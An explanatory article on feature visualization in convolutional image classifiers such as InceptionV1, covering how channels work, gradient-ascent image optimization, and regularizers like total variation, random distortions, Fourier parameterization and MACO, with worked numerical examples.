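# Feature visualization of channels in convolutional image networks, and the channel as a unit of analysis

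## What is a channel, and why would anyone study one?

Feature visualization is a method for finding what one part of an image-recognition network responds to. A researcher chooses the part, starts from an image of random noise, and adjusts the pixels step by step to make that part respond as strongly as possible. The resulting image is a clue to what the part detects. In most of this work the part is a channel, which is the full grid of responses that one learned filter gives across an image. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks work inside. It matured through work on convolutional networks, which became the standard programs for sorting photographs into categories in the 2010s.

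Such networks need explaining because nobody wrote their rules. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, until its answers improve, and even a small network of this kind has several million weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on tools for inspecting networks, points out that the input and output are easy to read, because the input is pixel colours and the output is class labels with probabilities. The numbers the network computes in between have no labels.

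### A convolution worked by hand

A convolutional network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which turns grids of numbers into new grids. A layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights. It multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products, then slides the filter along one step and repeats the calculation with the same weights. Finally, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative sum with zero.

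The filter −1, 0, 1 fits in four places on a strip of six pixels with brightnesses 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1.

| Pixels under the filter | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 5 | −1 + 0 + 5 = 4 | 4 |
| 1, 5, 5 | −1 + 0 + 5 = 4 | 4 |
| 5, 5, 1 | −5 + 0 + 1 = −4 | 0 |

The results, 0, 4, 4, 0, form a channel. It is high where the strip goes from dark to bright, reading left to right, and zero where the brightness is even or falling. Each filter produces one channel, so applying the mirror-image filter, 1, 0, −1, to the same strip gives a second channel, 0, 0, 0, 4, which marks the step back down to dark.

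Filters in a real network are square, cover every channel of the layer below at once, and usually add a constant before the ReLU, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same. A seven-by-seven filter applied to a colour image has 147 weights, 49 each for red, green and blue.

### Neurons, directions and other terms

The channels of a layer stack into a block of numbers. Two of the block's axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A neuron is one cell of this block, at one position in one channel, and the number in the cell is its activation. The strip above produced two channels and eight neurons. When researchers want one number for a whole channel, they usually average its activations over all positions, which gives 2 for the first channel and 1 for the second. The average discards location, so a channel with activations 2, 2, 2, 2 would score the same as one with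 0, 4, 4, 0.

The receptive field of a neuron is the part of the input that can affect it. On the strip it is three pixels wide. If another three-number filter is run over the results, each neuron in that second layer depends on five pixels. Receptive fields keep growing with depth, so a late neuron can respond to a whole dog's head, while an early one can respond only to something as small as an edge.

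Researchers also describe a layer as an activation space with one axis per channel. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of channels, and a single channel is the case where all the weight falls on one axis. Adding the two channels of the example in equal parts gives 0, 4, 4, 4, which marks a change whether brightness rises or falls, as neither channel does alone. A feature is a property of images that the network represents, and "a step in brightness, up or down" would be a feature that matches a direction but no single channel. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed tracing networks connection by connection, defines a feature more formally as any function that turns an input into one number. It reserves "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to something a person can put into words.

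"Unit" is the general term for whatever single part is under study. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses it for neurons, channels, directions and the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

The literature uses these terms loosely, especially "neuron". *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that popularized the method, gives separate formulas for a neuron and a channel, then mostly writes "neuron" for both. In these papers, a label such as 4e:55 normally means channel 55 of the layer mixed4e at every position, even where the text says "neuron". Other papers call a channel a "filter", "feature map" or "activation map".

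### InceptionV1

That layer name comes from InceptionV1, the network behind most of the results on channels. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it under the name GoogLeNet, and a group of seven such networks won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Some labels are hard to tell apart, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, and so many are dog breeds that a good share of the network's channels concern dogs. The winning group's top five guesses omitted the correct label on 6.67% of the test images. A single network, given one view of each image, made the same error on about 10% of the validation images.

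The design has three ordinary convolutions followed by nine blocks. Each block runs filters of three sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side, along with a branch that pools neighbouring values, and joins the resulting channels into one stack. Researchers treat each block as a layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, a later article on mapping what the network represents, uses the same layer names as they do.

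| Layers | Positions per channel | Channels in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 |

The published design has 7,280 channels if you count every filter, or 5,808 without the small intermediate filters inside the blocks. That is a lot, but a small group of people could look at a picture of every channel, and some groups have done so.

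*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though the article's authors did not yet know why. Findings about InceptionV1's channels therefore come from a favourable case, and applying them to other networks requires separate evidence.

### Why the channel came first

In the published design, layer mixed4a has 512 channels of 196 positions each, or 100,352 neurons, which is too many to explain one at a time. But the 196 neurons in a channel all apply the same weights, each to its own patch of the image, so they respond to the same pattern in different places (neurons near the border differ slightly because their filters extend past the edge). An explanation of one neuron therefore covers the rest of its channel. This reduces the number of explanations needed from 100,352 to 512, and is the strongest reason for treating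 the channel as the unit of analysis.

Researchers can also divide the block in other ways. They can look at all 512 channels at a single position, which shows what the network detects there but leaves many detections mixed together. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also uses a mathematical factorization to find groups of channels and positions that are active together. The groups are few and often easy to interpret, but they apply to only one image, so each new image needs a new set. A channel is the same object in every image, so a researcher can study it once and reuse the label. However, analyzing whole channels loses information about location, as the averaging example showed. Knowing that a floppy-ear channel helped classify a photograph as a Labrador is less informative than knowing that it did so at the ear.

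A second reason lies in how layers connect. Each filter has a separate small grid of weights for every channel in the layer below. Where the filter is 5×5, 25 numbers describe everything that one lower channel contributes directly to one higher channel. A positive weight means that activity at that offset raises the higher channel, and a negative weight means that activity there lowers it. If a person knows what both channels detect, the grid becomes readable, and Olah and colleagues built their programme on this. (InceptionV1 complicates matters by squeezing the lower channels through a 1×1 convolution first. They multiply the two sets of weights together and accept that this skips one ReLU.)

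This second reason is weaker than it seems. The same multiplication gives the weight between any two directions, as they note in their own glossary, so the wiring diagram doesn't require researchers to study only individual channels. The network's architecture already defines the channels, so researchers don't have to search for them. The ReLU acts on each channel separately, which might encourage features to align with channels during training, but that is a separate question. Weight sharing explains why researchers should study a channel instead of its 196 neurons separately, but not why they should study one channel instead of a mix of several.

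### The precedent in neuroscience

Physiologists were studying one unit at a time before these networks existed. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had spent hours recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex without getting any response to spots of light. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that "the cell went off like a machine gun" when they slid a glass slide with a black dot on it into their instrument. The cell was responding to the moving line of shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to the dot.

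In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cells. They classed 233 as simple, meaning that light raised the cell's firing in some areas of its receptive field and suppressed it in others. Some simple cells had just two such areas, side by side. The best stationary stimulus for these cells was an edge lying exactly along the boundary, bright on one side and dark on the other, and uniform illumination had almost no effect. The filter −1, 0, 1 behaves in much the same way, giving zero for a uniform strip and its largest output for a step in the right place.

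With a simple cell, a map of the two kinds of area was usually enough to predict roughly how the cell would respond to a new shape. This method failed for the other 70 cells, which they called complex. One did not respond to round spots of any size, and they found a stimulus that worked, a horizontal slit, only by trying many shapes. Channels deep in a network pose a similar problem. The weights of a first-layer filter apply to pixels, so a person can look at them directly, but those of a later filter apply to other channels, so finding the best stimulus requires a search, which feature visualization automates.

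The word "feature" came from the same field. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled a report from ten years earlier that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different specific pattern, a job that engineers were beginning to call "feature extraction". His 1972 paper, *Single Units and Sensation*, developed the idea into five "dogmas", which he called speculative. They include the claims that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, that each of these neurons represents something about as complex as what a word represents, and that rapid firing means high certainty that the neuron's "trigger feature" is present. With "channel" in place of "neuron" and "activation" in place of "firing", these claims are close to the working assumption behind pictures of channels.

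Single-cell recording in neuroscience is a clear historical precedent for feature visualization, but a weak argument for studying units one at a time. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, describe feature visualization as "the single-unit electrophysiology of artificial neural networks". But neuroscientists concentrated on single cells partly because their electrodes allowed little else, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) observe in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. That limit does not apply to artificial networks, where researchers can record every neuron at once. Newer recordings from brains also suggest that cells with one clear preference are fairly uncommon, and that cells without one often carry a good deal of information, especially when researchers analyse them as a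 population.

### Two kinds of picture

A dataset example is a real image that strongly activates the channel being studied. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network, often the training photographs, record the channel's activation on each, and keep the images with the highest values. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) calls these "natural exemplars" and shows people nine at a time. Dataset examples are varied, and researchers can also select images that activate the channel only moderately. But a photograph contains many things at once. If all nine show a dog on a lawn, the channel may respond to the dog, the grass, or a texture that both share.

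A feature visualization is an image optimized to activate a unit. For a channel, the optimization normally maximizes the activation averaged over all positions. As a result, the images for early layers, where receptive fields are small, show one small pattern tiled across the frame. This can be seen in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which pictures the channels of all nine blocks. Olah and colleagues argue that the method shows what causes a channel to respond, since everything in the image is there because it increased the response. A photograph that activates the channel may also contain things that didn't contribute, such as the lawn behind a dog. However, a feature visualization shows only a single extreme case, and it may not resemble any photograph the network will ever receive.

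So it is an open question how good these images are, and in particular whether someone who has studied them can predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. The other question is whether the channel is the right unit to visualize.

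## How is an image made that maximally activates a channel?

Training a network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error. To visualize a channel, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and uses the same kind of calculation to change an image's pixels to increase the channel's activation.

### The loop

1. Freeze the weights and fill an image with random noise.
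2. Run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Compute the objective, which is the one number that the loop should raise. For a channel, this is its average activation.
4. Work backward from the objective to the pixels to get the gradient. This has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the objective would rise if that value rose slightly.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
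6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the objective levels off.

As a formula, with x for the image, A for the objective and η for the step size, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η · ∂A(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The image is made by gradient ascent. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to all of them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets out the rules for that pass. At a convolution, the gradient is passed back using the same weights as in the forward pass. At a ReLU, it continues only where the input was above zero. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each group of neighbours, the whole gradient goes to the position that held that value.

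*Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) gives a short, complete program and applies it to ResNet50V2, a later image classifier than InceptionV1. The program starts with a 180 × 180 pixel image of faint noise around mid-grey and maximizes the channel's average activation, excluding positions near the border. At each of 30 steps, it rescales the gradient to the same overall length and changes a typical pixel value by about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Finally, it adjusts the result to a fixed contrast for display, so the contrast of the finished picture carries no information about the channel.

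### From small networks to ImageNet

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and named it activation maximization. They looked for

x* = arg max A(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

which means the image with the highest activation among all images of the same overall magnitude ρ. Without some such limit the problem may have no answer. A first-layer unit adds up weighted pixels, so (apart from any constant) doubling every pixel value doubles its activation. With the limit, the best image for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter.

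In "Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network", Erhan and colleagues used small, non-convolutional networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran gradient ascent from nine random starts for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because a deep unit can have more than one peak. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the starts no longer led to the same pattern. They thought that convolutional networks might still give good results on large images.

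Simonyan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They maximized the scores of whole classes and subtracted a penalty proportional to the squared pixel values instead of fixing the image's magnitude. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) then introduced a tool for visualizing features at every layer of such a network.

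### Choosing the objective

The loop is the same whichever number it maximizes. In the table, a(p, c) is the activation at position p of channel c, N is the number of positions, and s(k) is the network's score for class k.

| Objective | Formula | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a(p, c) | One copy of the pattern, at that neuron's position |
| One channel | (1/N) Σₚ a(p, c) | The pattern, repeated across the frame |
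| Negative of a channel | −(1/N) Σₚ a(p, c) | What pushes the channel lowest |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σₚ Σ꜀ a(p, c)² | More of whatever the layer already detects |
| Class score | s(k) | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | exp s(k) / Σⱼ exp s(j) | Evidence for the class, or against its rivals |

The filter −1, 0, 1 illustrates the difference between the first two rows. On a strip of eight pixels, each between 0 and 1, the filter fits in six places. A single edge, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, gives the channel 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 after the ReLU, an average of 0.33. The repeating strip 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, an average of 0.67. No other strip scores as high. Repetition raises the average because the ReLU turns the negative sums between the two edges into zeros, so the fall in brightness doesn't cancel the gain from the second edge.

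An image needs only one edge to maximally activate a single neuron. For example, the third neuron subtracts the third pixel from the fifth, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when the third pixel is 0 and the fifth is 1. The other six pixels have no effect on the neuron, so they receive no gradient and keep their random starting values.

Full-sized images should differ in the same way, according to *Native Objectives*, a documentation page for the feature visualization library Lucent. Lucent uses the channel objective by default, and its neuron objective uses the central position unless the user picks another. Repetition in a channel's image is therefore weak evidence about the channel. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) suggests that the tiling found in middle and deep layers may help a network cope with changes of pose and scale, but averaging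 over positions could produce the same tiling even if it doesn't help the network.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the channel objective to the outputs of a sparse autoencoder attached to a convolutional network, instead of to channels. At each of 2,048 steps, the gradient passes back through the autoencoder and the frozen network to update a 128 × 128 image.

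### Climbing from noise

During the ascent, each neuron with a positive sum pushes its right-hand pixel up and its left-hand pixel down. For the starting strip below, every entry of the gradient is 1/6 or −1/6, so a step size of 0.6 moves each pixel by 0.1. Pixels that reach 0 or 1 stay there.

| Step | Strip | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.10 |
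| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |

The first strip was slightly uneven and already contained two rises, which the ascent amplified. An ascent from a different starting strip can reach a lower activation. On the smooth ramp 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, every neuron is active, and the pushes on the four middle pixels cancel. Only the two pixels at each end move, and the ascent stops at 0.33, half the maximum.

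A uniform grey strip doesn't change, because all six sums are zero and the ReLU blocks the gradient everywhere. This is one reason to start from noise, although Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image in a real network and still got recognizable classes. The constants that a real network adds before each ReLU can keep some ReLUs active on a blank input, and the last layers of their network gave each position its own weights, so different pixels could receive different gradients.

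Another remedy is to maximize the number that enters the channel's ReLU, which provides a gradient even when the channel outputs zero. The tutorial for Lucid, the software library released with *Feature Visualization*, does this for InceptionV1. The negative objective also needs the value before the ReLU, because no channel can fall below zero after it. On the strip, this change would remove the reward for repetition, because each fall would cancel a rise, and the single edge and the repeating strip would both score 0.33. Such exact cancellation is specific to a one-layer example, because deeper channels have many other ReLUs beneath them.

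### DeepDream

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced the whole-layer objective in *Inceptionism* (2015). They usually began with a photograph, chose a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected in it. If part of a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the first step made it more birdlike, which strengthened the bird-related activations on the next step, until a detailed bird appeared. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects, many of them animals because the network's training images were mostly of animals.

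The feedback comes from the squares in the formula. The gradient of a² is 2a, so an activation of 3 gets three times the push of an activation of 1. The code in Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, drops the factor of two and uses the layer's activations as the gradient. The result depends heavily on the starting photograph. It gives an impression of how complex a layer's features are, but a researcher can't tell from it which channel produced which part of the picture.

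### Scores and probabilities

An image for a whole class can be made to maximize either the class's score or its probability, which the network computes from all the scores with the softmax function. Simonyan and colleagues used the score because a probability can rise without any new evidence for the class. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98, although its own score hasn't changed. The images they made by maximizing the probability were less clear.

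This explanation isn't certain. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, offer another, which is that the gradient of a probability includes the probability as a factor. If a class starts with a probability of one in a thousand, that factor shrinks the gradient a thousandfold. Maximizing the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and they report that this works well. But *Feature Visualization* describes a closely related trick that seemed no better than using raw probabilities.

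The same choice exists for hidden channels, where researchers usually maximize the raw activation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this can also raise the activations of other units in the layer, sometimes above the target's. For example, an image optimized for "hartebeest" is also likely to strongly activate "impala", a similar antelope. So an image made for one channel may show something that several channels respond to.

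Class images also show what the network associates with a label. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that their images for "dumbbell" always included a weightlifter's arm, and suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without one.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

On a real network, the loop described so far produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture. *Feature Visualization* reports that tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. A long run usually shows some of what the channel detects, but the noise dominates. Nguyen and colleagues give an example for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of an influential 2012 classifier. The network classified the image as a bell pepper, but a person would see only coloured static. Researchers call this noise high-frequency because it changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas most of the variation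 in a photograph is gradual. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that naive optimization still often produces such noise when the target is a direction in activation space.

The optimizer is working properly even when it produces noise, because noisy images can score very well. Lucid's tutorial visualizes channel 476 of mixed4a several times, using 512 steps each time. The objective reaches 2,420 with no random distortion between steps, 1,853 with small random shifts, and 1,196 with larger shifts, rescaling and rotation. The comparison is rough, because each run scores the image after its own distortions. Still, the distortions are meant to make the image more legible, and the strongest ones cut the score by about half. Because the highest-scoring image is not the most informative one, researchers add constraints that keep the optimization away from noise.

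Noise of this kind is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network labels them differently. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the same loop can produce both. When it starts from random pixels, it tends to produce static that the network confidently labels. When it starts from a photograph of a school bus and maximizes "ostrich", it can produce an image that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels an ostrich.

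Changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit adds up 150,528 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every value by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by about 15. If the signs of the weights vary from pixel to pixel, the combined change looks like static. Zhu and Cangelosi add that networks can use fine patterns that people don't recognize, which would mean that some of the noise reflects what the network has learned.

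Part of it, however, comes from the network's construction. In the examples so far, the filter moved one pixel at a time. Many layers use a larger step, called a stride, to shrink the grid. A three-pixel filter moving along a strip of seven pixels with a stride of two covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and the others once, so if the filter's weights are equal, those two receive twice the gradient. In two dimensions the imbalance multiplies, and some pixels receive four times as much as others. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, trace the checkerboard patterns in gradients to this uneven overlap. The first layer of InceptionV1 has seven-by-seven filters with a stride of two, so a pixel away from the border is covered 9, 12 or 16 times, depending only on its position.

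Choosing a filter size that divides evenly by the stride doesn't solve the problem. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Smooth Deep Saliency* with a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1, and a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With a stride of two, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three. The gradient forms a regular grid even though the image is uniform. The effect is more extreme in ResNet50, which contains 1 × 1 filters with a stride of two that pass gradient to only a quarter of the positions in their input (*Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, 2023).

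Max pooling adds less regular noise, because the largest value in each group receives the whole gradient and its position varies from group to group. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the share of the gradient's strength in high frequencies at different layers of a ResNet50. This share jumped at each max-pooling step between blocks. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so learning can't be the main cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each group, reduced the high frequencies.

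Muzellec and colleagues studied maps of which pixels matter to a classification, not images of channels, but both rely on the same gradient. They also tested how well the gradient predicts the network's response to a small change in the image. Removing the gradient's high frequencies made the predictions only slightly worse, which suggests that much of the high-frequency content is uninformative.

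It is less clear whether these construction effects also explain adversarial examples. Odena and colleagues suggested that concentrating the gradient on a few pixels might make a network easier to fool, but they didn't test the idea. *Feature Visualization* describes strides and pooling as an important part of the cause and says the rest isn't fully understood. The cause affects how much a cleaner image leaves out. Removing a checkerboard that comes only from the stride loses nothing about the channel, but if the channel has learned to respond to fine texture, suppressing all fine texture hides part of what it detects.

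## What makes the image legible, and how much of it comes from the method?

Researchers keep the optimization from producing noise by building in information about what images normally look like. *Feature Visualization* places the ways of doing this on a scale that runs from adding nothing, which produces noise, to giving up optimization and searching a collection of real photographs. Images toward the photograph end are more realistic, but they can also contain more that has nothing to do with the channel.

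### Penalizing fine detail

The most direct method subtracts a penalty R(x) from the objective, with a weight λ that the researcher picks:

x* = arg max A(x) − λR(x)

Total variation is a common choice of penalty. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σᵢⱼ ( |xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ| + |xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ| )

*Hypersolid* (2026), a paper on learning image representations, still uses the formula, with λ = 2, when reconstructing photographs from a network's activations.

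The filter −1, 0, 1 shows how much can depend on λ. On a strip of eight pixels, uniform grey has a total variation of 0, the single edge 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 has 1, and the repeating strip 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 has 3. The table gives the average activation minus λ times the total variation.

| λ | Uniform grey | Single edge | Repeating strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
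| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.53 |

The repeating strip scores highest when λ is below 0.17, the single edge when λ is between 0.17 and 0.33, and grey when λ is above 0.33. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring strip might call the filter a stripe detector, an edge detector or a dead unit, depending on λ, which is not a property of the filter.

Blurring works without an explicit penalty. In each round the program replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy, r(x), before adding the gradient:

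xₜ₊₁ = r(xₜ) + η · ∂A(xₜ)/∂xₜ

Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that this form also allows operations r that have no gradient. Averaging each pixel with its two neighbours cuts the contrast of the strip 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 to a third, but it also turns the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 into the ramp 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1.

Both methods therefore suppress real edges along with the noise, and many early channels detect edges. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar value, so the two sides of an edge hardly mix.

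### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another family of methods distorts the image by a small random amount before each step and computes the gradient from the distorted copy. The program is then maximizing the average of A(τ(x)) over many random distortions τ, so an image scores high only if it keeps activating the channel after being distorted.

Random shifts mainly remove noise that lines up with a layer's stride. For example, the filter 1, −1 with a stride of two gives 1 at all four placements on the strip 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. After a shift of one pixel, every placement gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Random shifts therefore lower the average to 0.5, roughly what the filter would score with a stride of one. This removes the extra activation from lining up with the stride, but the filter still responds to alternating pixels.

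Rotation and scaling affect fine texture as well as the grid. A rotation of five degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels, so a fine texture can't stay aligned across the whole image. As a result, the image for a channel that does respond to precise fine texture is coarser than it should be.

### Optimizing waves instead of pixels

A program normally stores an image as pixel values, but it can store the same image as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. The Fourier transform converts pixels to waves and back without losing anything. In *Feature Visualization*, the optimizer adjusts the waves, and each wave is scaled by a fixed multiplier, larger for broad waves than for fine ones.

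An image of two pixels shows what the multipliers do. Its broad wave is the sum of the two values, and its fine wave is their difference, d. Suppose the program stores the difference as d = 0.1z and adjusts z. The gradient for z is a tenth of the gradient for d, and a change in z moves d by only a tenth as much. Plain gradient ascent therefore changes the difference 100 times more slowly than before. (Adam, the optimizer that the article uses, evens out the step sizes between coordinates, so with Adam the factor would be closer to 10.)

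This change of coordinates doesn't move the peaks of the objective. At a peak, no small change to the pixels raises the activation, however the program represents them. But the objective has many peaks, and the path of the ascent determines which one it reaches. An ascent that moves mostly along broad waves tends to reach a smoother image than one that moves pixel by pixel.

The multipliers come from photographs, in which broad waves carry most of the energy. The article scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the article measures their correlations in the training set and has the optimizer adjust three uncorrelated mixtures of them instead.

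It isn't clear whether the new coordinates only speed up the ascent or also change where it ends. The article reports that images keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so the ascent has not reached a peak and may just be slow. But it also reports that the new coordinates seem to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off. Every run stops after a limited number of steps, so the coordinates affect the published image either way.

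The 2017 recipe combines these coordinates with random distortions. It runs for 2,560 steps, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, and repeats the following at each step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees, from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
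6. Crop off the padding.

### Several images of one channel

A legible image can still mislead by showing only one of the things that activate a channel. Erhan and colleagues found that different random starts often led to nearly the same picture, so repeating the optimization from a new start may not reveal the others. *Feature Visualization* instead optimizes several images together and adds a term to the objective that favors differences between them.

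The term compares Gram matrices, which researchers had used to transfer the style of one picture to another. For one image, each entry of the matrix G multiplies the activations of two channels, i and j, at every position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ a(p, i) · a(p, j)

The matrix records which channels are active together, but not where. For example, activations of 0, 4, 4, 0 in one channel and 0, 0, 0, 4 in another give G₁₁ = 32, G₂₂ = 16 and G₁₂ = 0. Rearranging the positions in both channels in the same way leaves these numbers unchanged, so an image can't count as different just because its contents have moved. The diversity term then sums the cosine similarity of the matrices over all pairs of images, m and n, and reverses the sign:

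C = −Σₘ Σₙ≠ₘ (vec Gₘ · vec Gₙ) / (‖vec Gₘ‖ ‖vec Gₙ‖)

Here vec writes out a matrix as one long list. The program maximizes C together with the channel's activation.

For channel 97 of mixed4a, the term produced four different curved patterns where ordinary optimization had given one. Channel 143 of the same layer is a more serious case, because the single image suggested a wrong label. It showed two eyes and downward curves, as if the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which pointed to fur texture instead. Dataset examples broadly agreed, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For channel 9 of mixed5a, the diverse images showed several kinds of ball. (For channel 55 of mixed4e, they showed cats, foxes and cars.)

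The article warns that the term's pressure on images to differ can also produce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. Eyes that appear in only some of the images are therefore weak evidence that the channel responds to eyes. The images may also differ in unnatural ways, such as by mixing footballs with golf balls instead of showing each in its own image. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference to use.

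Changing the starting image can also produce varied results. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took the 1,000 validation images that most strongly activated a hidden unit of CaffeNet, grouped similar ones, and started one optimization from the average of 15 images in each group. The optimized images did not vary noticeably for units in the first two layers. From the third layer on they differed, at first in pose and colour, and in later layers in the kind of object.

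These starting images also supply content. Some images they optimized for the class "grocery store" looked like rows of fruit, and the network's first label for two of them was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. They expected that unregularized optimization would have put "grocery store" first, so the start and the regularizer together had outweighed the objective. The fruit was already in the average photograph from which the ascent began, though it may still be a fair picture of the class, since many of the training photographs for that class show rows of fruit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which adapts feature visualization to image generators, goes further by starting from an image already steered toward the target feature.

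### Fixing the spectrum: MACO

The 2017 recipe works poorly on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding filters over it. They found that the images had much more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. They suggest that the recipe's small multipliers on high frequencies slow the buildup of fine detail, but that in a deep enough network it eventually appears anyway.

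Their method, MACO, replaces the multipliers with a fixed limit. Every wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each amplitude to its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[A(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))]

Here r holds the fixed amplitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. E is the average over added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image. The optimization takes 256 steps. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because experiments on human vision show that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

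Because MACO fixes the spectrum, all its images have the same overall balance of coarse and fine detail. A channel that responds to smooth sky and one that responds to wire mesh get equal amounts of fine texture, so a reader can't learn anything about either channel from that amount. A transparency mask can hide parts of the image where the gradients were small, but it doesn't change the optimization.

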